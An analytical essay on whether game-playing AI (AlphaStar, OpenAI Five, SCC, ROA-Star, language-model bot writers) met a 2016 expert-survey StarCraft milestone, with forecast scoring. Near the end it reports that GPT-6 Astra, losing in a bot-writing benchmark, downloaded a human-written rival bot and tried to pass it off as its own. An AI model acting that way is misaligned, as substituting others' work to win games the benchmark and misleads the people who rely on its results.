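The title of the Metaculus question about top-ten players sets a lower bar than the survey did, since AI has to beat only one of the ten and the title doesn't mention video or winning half the games. That is still a higher bar than beating "a professional", so Metaculus could rule that AI had impressively defeated a professional in January 2019 but had not defeated a top-ten player almost five years later.

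The question opened about two weeks after Serral, the 2018 world champion, played AlphaStar at BlizzCon. Those games evidently did not count, presumably because they were informal. If they had, the question would already have been answered when it opened.

The ruling shows that nobody produced a qualifying win in those four years, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have. DeepMind had stopped trying to reach elite players' level by the time the question opened, and forecasters had to predict whether any laboratory would want to try as well as whether it would succeed. Survey respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would want to try.

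### The survey milestone, clause by clause

The survey asked when it would be feasible for a machine to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. AlphaStar's results have to be compared with each of these conditions.

"The best human players" decides most of the argument. AlphaStar beat professionals in December 2018, including MaNa, who was then ranked 13th in the world. The ladder version, which had tighter limits, was not close to the top. By Blizzard's formula, the Protoss agent, rated 6,275, had this chance of winning a game against TLO, rated 6,336:

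Φ((6,275 − 6,336)/568) ≈ 46%

The Terran agent had about a 31 percent chance of beating a professional who was himself well below the champions, and the Zerg agent had about a 19 percent chance, so two of the three agents were clearly weaker than he was. Even if the Protoss agent's true strength had been two standard errors above its rating, it would have won only about one game in five against a player rated 7,000.

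The condition about winning half the games doesn't set a number of games. AlphaStar won five of its six games against MaNa, which is enough if he counts as one of the best. If Levermore's figure for Serral is right, AlphaStar also met the condition against a recent world champion, but three games are weak evidence. A program with a 10 percent chance of winning each game, roughly what the ladder ratings imply for the Protoss agent against a player like Serral, would win at least two of three about 3 percent of the time. A program with a 40 percent chance would do so about 35 percent of the time. The result therefore suggests either that AlphaStar was better than its rating or that the convention's equipment handicapped Serral badly, but three arcade games are too few to tell which.

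The video condition is the easiest to judge. AlphaStar did not meet it in any of its games, because it received a list of units as data. Levermore thought the wording allowed a system to train on other information as long as it used only the video while playing. This reading is sensible, but AlphaStar still falls short because it also used the list while playing.

A laboratory might be able to train a second network to read the screen, as one commenter proposed. But that network would have to infer or do without the facts on AlphaStar's list that the screen doesn't directly show, and it would have to work quickly enough for a real-time game. The combined system would probably have played somewhat worse than AlphaStar, which was already below the required level on the ladder.

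The survey set no speed limit, which removes the main objection to the December matches. Even if Korzekwa and others are right that AlphaStar beat MaNa through speed, such a win satisfies the survey's wording. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, explained that speed matters more in StarCraft than in chess or Go because a machine could become superhuman at those games only by finding better moves. In StarCraft it could also execute moves better, which makes new strategies possible.

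Some respondents may still have assumed a human-like speed, since the question described StarCraft as a test of planning. Under that assumption, the ladder games are the relevant evidence, and the answer is no. Otherwise, the best candidate is the December version, which nobody tested against the world's top few players. Removing the limit might not have been enough, since doing so made the agent weaker in DeepMind's short training runs.

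### "Feasible" and "done"

The last part of the test is the word "feasible", which in the 2016 survey meant that a top laboratory could do it in under a year. Zhang and colleagues used a different standard in 2019, "achieved and made public". AlphaStar clearly did not meet the StarCraft milestone by that standard, because the video condition alone rules it out.

Levermore graded the 2016 answers by a standard close to the later one. He counted a task as feasible by a given date if someone had publicly done it within a year of that date. He acknowledged that this was conservative, because a laboratory might be able to do a task but not do it, or do it without telling anyone. An outsider can apply this rule, which is a large advantage over the survey's definition.

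Grace had applied the survey's definition more directly when she judged the Atari milestone in 2020. DeepMind's system had beaten the human baseline on 57 games, but the survey had asked about all Atari games, of which there are several hundred. Because other researchers had picked 50 of the 57 roughly at random from the full list, she inferred that a good laboratory could master the rest within a year, and judged that the milestone was more likely than not feasible. Three years later, Levermore marked it as unmet.

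The same argument for StarCraft involves more guesswork. Within a year, a laboratory would have had to add vision and either improve from the top 0.1 or 0.2 percent of the ladder to champion level or loosen the speed limit and hope that this made up the difference. DeepMind's pace suggests this was possible, since it trained its final agents in only 44 days, and little more than two years earlier its program could not beat the easiest built-in opponent. But further progress meant beating much stronger players, and professionals had already found weaknesses in AlphaStar's play.

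Irpan recalled having no trouble believing that AlphaStar would be "ridiculously superhuman" six months after the January 2019 broadcast. DeepMind's published results fell well short of that, but in November 2019 he still thought the belief had been reasonable.

The verdict therefore depends on the reading:

| Opponents | Input | Standard | Did AlphaStar meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| professionals | any | done | yes, in December 2018 |
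| the very best players | any | done | no, unless the BlizzCon games count |
| professionals | video | done | no |
| professionals | video | feasible within a year | probably |
| the very best players | video | feasible within a year | unknown |
| the very best players | video | done | no |

The survey asked the question in the fifth row. Alexander and Levermore both answered the one in the last row, which is the closest question that can be checked, and "no" is the right answer to it. A year of serious work by DeepMind in 2020 might well have been enough for a "yes" on the fifth row, but nobody tried, so a confident "yes" would be a prediction of what would have happened.

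Whether the researchers were too cautious or too optimistic also depends on whether AlphaStar met the milestone. In the fixed-probability form, they gave a 10 percent chance after two years and 50 percent after five. If AlphaStar met the milestone in December 2018, two and a half years after the survey, they were somewhat too cautious, since a straight line between their two answers gives about a 17 percent chance by then. If AlphaStar did not meet it, the milestone was still unmet at their 50 percent date in 2021, and they look too optimistic.

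### Why the ruling did not change the score

Levermore edited his post on 3 March to reflect new views on two milestones, StarCraft and one called "Explain". The researchers' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, which is slightly worse. The StarCraft reversal accounted for none of the rise.

He tested the forecasts 5.5 years after the survey and rounded each one down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about. If the 10 percent date had not yet arrived, he rounded up to 10 percent. The StarCraft forecast had passed its 50 percent date at 5 years but not its 90 percent date at 10 years, so it counted as a 50 percent forecast. A 50 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the judge decides it came true.

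The "Explain" milestone was for an AI to explain its choice of moves in a computer game. Alexander had suggested counting it as met, partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves to him in a game of chess. Levermore then played Scrabble against ChatGPT, asked about its moves and agreed. The researchers had given this milestone a 10 percent chance after 5 years and 50 percent after 10, so it counted as a 10 percent forecast. Its penalty went from (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the average over 32 milestones rose by

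0.80 ÷ 32 = 0.025

Applying his rule to every row of Levermore's published table gives the same result:

| Counted forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | unmet | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | met or unmet | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 32 | | 6.80 |

The average is 6.80 ÷ 32 = 0.2125. If "Explain" is counted as unmet, the total is 6.00 and the average is 0.1875. These averages round to the two published scores. Exchanging one milestone for the other also explains why the number of met milestones stayed at ten.

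Levermore also compared the researchers with imaginary panels, whose dates were the researchers' own, all made later or earlier by a fixed factor. He published these panels' scores both before and after the edit, so they provide a second check.

| Dates compared with the real ones | StarCraft counts as | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 10% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
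| unchanged | 50% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 50% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times closer | 50% | 0.26 | 0.29 |

"Explain" made every panel's score worse by about 0.025. The StarCraft reversal made up for this in the two more sceptical panels, which gave later dates, but it did not affect the real researchers' score. A panel that expected everything to take 1.2 times as long would have reached 50 percent on StarCraft only after six years, so its forecast at 5.5 years counted as 10 percent. Calling the milestone unmet cut that panel's penalty from 0.81 to 0.01.

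Levermore concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job, but their score gives only modest support for this. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met and gave each a 28 percent chance would have scored about 0.216, almost exactly what the researchers got. Rounding is part of the reason, since it turned a forecast that had nearly reached 50 percent into 10 percent. Levermore also judged that AI had progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the researchers expected. Some of the slowness in games is probably due to lack of interest. He thought AI had not beaten people at Angry Birds mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried. DeepMind was no longer working on StarCraft after 2019.

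### The dates that have passed since

As of December 2026, the 2016 panel's 90 percent date for StarCraft and the 2022 panel's median date, which Alexander gives as 2025, have both passed. Unless a later system has met the milestone, both panels were too optimistic, the 2016 panel by much more.

| Forecast | Chance given | Penalty if met | Penalty if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed-probability form | 90% by mid-2026 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
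| 2016, fixed-year form | 55% by mid-2026 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 50% by 2025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whether the milestone has been met made no difference in 2023, but it now matters a great deal for the first of these forecasts. Under Levermore's rule, the change comes a little later because he allowed a year for a feasible task to become a public result. A forecast for mid-2026 would be tested in mid-2027, and StarCraft would still count as 50 percent until then. A straight line between the 50 and 90 percent dates gives 86 percent after 9.5 years, and therefore a higher penalty of 0.74 if the milestone is unmet.

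Levermore left the fixed-year answers out of his scoring because none of their dates had arrived. The ten-year date has now arrived, and if the StarCraft milestone is still unmet, the 12 people who gave fixed-year answers were much more accurate. Their caution probably came from the form of the question, so their accuracy isn't good evidence that they knew more about StarCraft.

In 2023, Angry Birds was the only milestone on Alexander's list that had missed the date by which it was given a 90 percent chance of being reached. One in ten such forecasts should fail, so a single miss doesn't prove overconfidence. StarCraft would be another game on Alexander's list.

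### Whether OpenAI Five beat the world champions

AI did not beat the best StarCraft players, though it played nearly the full game. It beat the best Dota 2 players in a restricted version of the game.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 heroes, with no illusions or summoned units. A forecast that a machine would "beat the world champions" at this version came true that day, in the ordinary sense of winning a match.

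Two games are too few to show whether the bots were better than OG. The bots' 12 straight wins against professional teams are stronger evidence of their skill. If their chance of winning was the same in every game, it had to be at least 78 percent for a streak that long to have even a 5 percent chance of happening. The bots almost certainly met the survey's StarCraft standard, winning at least half the games, against professional teams facing them for the first time. The Arena showed that they might not meet it against opponents with time to study them.

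OpenAI Five never played Dota 2 with all 117 heroes and the usual items. Someone who had bet in 2016 on a machine beating the champions at the full game would therefore not have won the bet in April 2019. If the bet had used the survey's word "feasible", the result would be less certain. OpenAI's experiment with 80 heroes suggests that a year might have been enough for the full game, but its slow progress with 25 is a reason to doubt it.

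The April win also didn't fulfil OpenAI's own forecast from June 2018. It came eight months late, at an event OpenAI organised. The rules still excluded items that let a player control several units, so even without the deadline the bots would have narrowly missed OpenAI's condition that only the heroes would be limited.

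## Later attempts to meet the conditions left open

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five left three conditions unmet. AlphaStar had not beaten the very best StarCraft II players, OpenAI Five had played with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and neither system had played from the screen alone. Later StarCraft II systems came closest to meeting the first condition, and one won three of five games against one of the world's top players.

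### Stronger opponents in StarCraft II

On 21 June 2020, a system called StarCraft Commander (SCC) beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, each 2–0 in a best-of-three match. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a design close to AlphaStar's. The company inspir.ai trained the system on about 105,000 human games and then in a league with exploiters. Each agent played the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft, compared with up to 200 for AlphaStar.

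If SCC had been as strong as its opponents, it would have won all four games about 6 percent of the time, so it was probably stronger under the match conditions. But those conditions were much like AlphaStar's in December 2018. Both sides played Terran on a single map, and SCC used the raw interface.

SCC's speed is disputed too. Its average rose during training from 250 to about 400 actions per minute (APM), with peaks below 1,000. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to top human players. Huang, Wu and colleagues object that SCC had no APM limit and was much faster than people. Their 2023 paper from the Chinese company Tencent, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, is about a rival system. SCC's average is close to MaNa's 390, but as with AlphaStar, the average doesn't show how fast it acted in fights.

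TIME and TooDming were more impressed by SCC's economy than by its unit control, which they thought could still improve. SCC raided and expanded constantly, as top professionals do. Against TIME it also landed large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can turn into ground units. Human players seldom do this, but some then adopted the idea. Hayward had found that kind of innovation missing from AlphaStar.

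SenseTime (2022), another Chinese company, announced that its system DI-star had reached "parity with top professional players" after five weeks of training and 100 million games. The announcement is weak evidence because it names no opponents and gives no scores or limits on how fast the system could act.

Tencent's system, ROA-Star, had a much more thorough test. Huang and colleagues invited four professionals who specialised in Protoss and gave three of them 20 games each:

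| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2nd | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19th | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25th | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39th | 10–10 |

ROA-Star averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, with peaks below 800, and had to wait about 130 milliseconds between decisions. It played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. Huang and colleagues mention no camera restriction.

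These results don't support Huang and colleagues' description of the system as "superhuman". It won 32 of 60 games, or 53 percent, against the three players who each played it 20 times, which is well within the range that chance would produce between equals. The games against herO are even less conclusive, because a system with only a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win at least three of five about 16 percent of the time.

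Still, herO was a much stronger opponent than MaNa or TLO. The five games formed two best-of-three matches. ROA-Star won the first 2–0 and lost the second 1–2. If herO counts as one of "the best human players", ROA-Star has a better claim than AlphaStar to have met that part of the researchers' survey question, though it did not meet the condition about video.

The match also raises a doubt about Metaculus' ruling that no AI had beaten a top-ten player by 30 November 2023. Huang and colleagues introduce herO as the winner of a 2022 tournament and presented their paper at a conference in December 2023, so the games almost certainly took place while the question was open. Perhaps herO was outside the top ten once players of the other races were counted, or the question's detailed rules excluded private games with one race on one map. Or perhaps nobody told the administrators about the result.

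### What happened when professionals could study the machine

ROA-Star's longer matches come closest to the test that AlphaStar never had. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed each played ten games on one day and ten more a week later, all against the same fixed agent. They could watch recordings during the breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses.

ROA-Star led all three players early on, and its win rate then fell as they learned. Huang and colleagues emphasise that it finished at 50 percent or better against each of them, and conclude that nobody found a strategy that kept beating it. But the final figure includes the early games. ROA-Star would have won a best-of-five match against every player, so it must have won at least three of the first five games. Against Jieshi and MacSed, that leaves at most

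10 − 3 = 7 wins in the last 15 games

or 47 percent. This is a gradual loss of advantage, unlike the collapse that OpenAI Five suffered against the team that beat it ten times in a row. It is unclear what another 20 games would have done.

Tencent had designed ROA-Star to be hard to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses as the main agent improved. They therefore gave most of their exploiters a particular human strategy to follow, in one of two ways:

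- Some started from a copy of the current main agent and perfected a strategy with which it already won often. These looked for mistakes in the control of units.
- Others started from the imitation stage and learned a strategy that the main agent carried out badly. They received a reward for each correct building or unit in the plan, up to the first mistake.

Huang and colleagues also rewarded scouting. A second network estimated what the opponent had built under the fog of war, with a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability it assigned to the true answer. The agent's reward was the drop in this penalty. Suppose the opponent has built a Dark Shrine, which allows invisible units. If a scout's discovery raises the network's estimate from 20 to 80 percent, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.22, and the agent receives a reward of 1.39. Scouting a place that reveals nothing new brings no reward.

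The changes seem to have worked, at least against other programs. After ten days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 1 percent of its games against its hardest opponent in the two leagues, while ROA-Star won 44 percent against its own hardest opponent. ROA-Star also stopped a professional's "cannon rush", an early attack with armed towers that had easily beaten the original AlphaStar on the ladder. The comparison with the rebuilt AlphaStar is less certain because Tencent trained that version for much less time than DeepMind had trained the original.

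### The unrestricted game

SCC and ROA-Star beat stronger opponents than AlphaStar had, but they played a narrower game. On the ladder, AlphaStar had used all three races on four maps. Wang and colleagues say they trained SCC to play only one race to save computation. SCC did better than expected outside its training conditions, winning at least 96 of 100 games against each race played by the game's strongest cheating computer player, even on a map it had never seen. That is encouraging, but games against a built-in opponent don't show whether a professional could find SCC's weaknesses.

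In Dota 2, OpenAI retired OpenAI Five before attempting the full hero pool or the control of several units against professionals.

### Playing from the screen alone

SCC and ROA-Star received lists of units from the game, as AlphaStar did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually get even more help. Many researchers test them through TextStarCraft II, a 2024 interface that describes the game in words. According to *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), this interface shifted the focus from micromanagement to high-level strategy. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests in several video games, also pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks, so the model does not have to play in real time.

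Even so, the opponents in these tests are mostly the game's built-in computer players, which have ten difficulty levels. The top three levels cheat. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models in the original TextStarCraft II study beat level 5. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (February 2026) describes an agent that predicts the effects of a plan and revises it before acting. This raised its win rate by 30, 15 and 30 percent against levels 5, 6 and 7.

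These results are far below those of the specialised systems. AlphaStar and SCC each won at least 95 percent of games against level 7 when they had only imitated people and had not yet practised against themselves. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that existing tests of language models leave out some races and many possible actions, and they built SC2Arena to include them.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok language models, proposed a far harder test in November 2025. He said that Grok 5 would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. The game is similar to Dota 2, with two teams of five heroes attacking each other's bases. Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and would act no faster than a human.

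Musk's terms address the two main complaints about the 2019 matches. Grok would see the game through a camera pointed at a monitor, so it would have to find information on the screen as a player does, without receiving exact data on every visible unit. The speed limit is meant to prevent Grok from winning through superhuman reactions or clicking. As with AlphaStar, the limit's effectiveness would depend largely on whether it also covered short bursts.

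The terms do not specify the number of games, the choice of heroes or whether the team can practise against Grok. A short match could therefore lead to the same argument as OpenAI Five's win over OG. As of early December 2026, it is uncertain whether the match has taken place. A win by Grok would not settle a forecast about StarCraft or Dota 2, but it would make it much harder to argue that playing from a screen was beyond AI's ability.

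### Language models that write StarCraft bots

In autumn 2026, language models also competed at the original StarCraft by writing programs to play it. For *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model could compile its program, run practice games against other bots and read summaries of those games. In the first published round, in September, 50 bots from ten models played one another, as well as three simple demonstration bots and nine competitive bots written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were roughly tied for first among the models.

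The rankings drew less attention than an incident on 2 October, when GPT-6 Astra was doing badly in a match against Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that Astra downloaded Stardust, the top-rated human-written bot, and tried to use it instead of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), McPheeters said a few hours later that the restored entry could beat top-level bots.

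Results were more modest in the next round, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 15 October 2026). GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the models, but its bots won only 7 percent of their games against the three best human-written bots. McPheeters thinks the one-hour limit partly explains the low win rate. However, the maps had only two starting positions, and McPheeters considers real bot tournaments significantly harder.

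The models that did best had usually practised most against strong bots. Practice may have improved their programs, or the better models may have been more likely to practise.

Writing a bot tests different skills from playing the game. AlphaStar, for example, could play at Grandmaster level but could not write code. The language model makes its decisions before the match, when it has time to read, test and correct its code. During the match, the finished program runs at machine speed, and the model does not have to interpret a screen or respond to an ambush. A good result therefore shows skill in programming and in learning from practice games, but a model that writes an excellent bot could still be far too slow to play the game directly.

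The contest also included no human players. Professionals still beat the best StarCraft bots easily in 2018, and Astra's 7 percent against the best bots doesn't show how it would do against a person.

### Too hard, or not tried?

DeepMind's decision to stop in 2019 is the simplest evidence for a lack of effort. Later systems strengthen the case because they needed less computing power. ROA-Star's main agent trained on about 44 billion steps of play, compared with 190 billion for AlphaStar's, and ROA-Star still beat herO three times. A laboratory with DeepMind's resources could presumably have gone further.

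Lack of effort is also much of the reason these games were so restricted. Inspir.ai stuck to a single race, and OpenAI used a small hero pool and data instead of video, all partly to save time and money. But OpenAI made slow progress with extra heroes, which suggests that at least the small hero pool also hid a real difficulty.

For language models, the evidence points more towards difficulty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still measuring their progress at StarCraft II against built-in opponents, with simplified controls and sometimes with the game paused. One problem is that these models think too slowly for a real-time game. This may not apply to a specialised system, which could learn to read the screen without composing its plans in words.

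Repeatedly beating the very best players also looks hard in itself. Tencent targeted AlphaStar's weaknesses, trained for 50 days on a single race and map, and still lost its early lead as professionals studied the agent. More training might have restored the lead, but only a longer series could show that. Such a series need not cost much. Under the terms Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed accepted, their 60 games cost Tencent 6,000 yuan in fees, or roughly 850 dollars.
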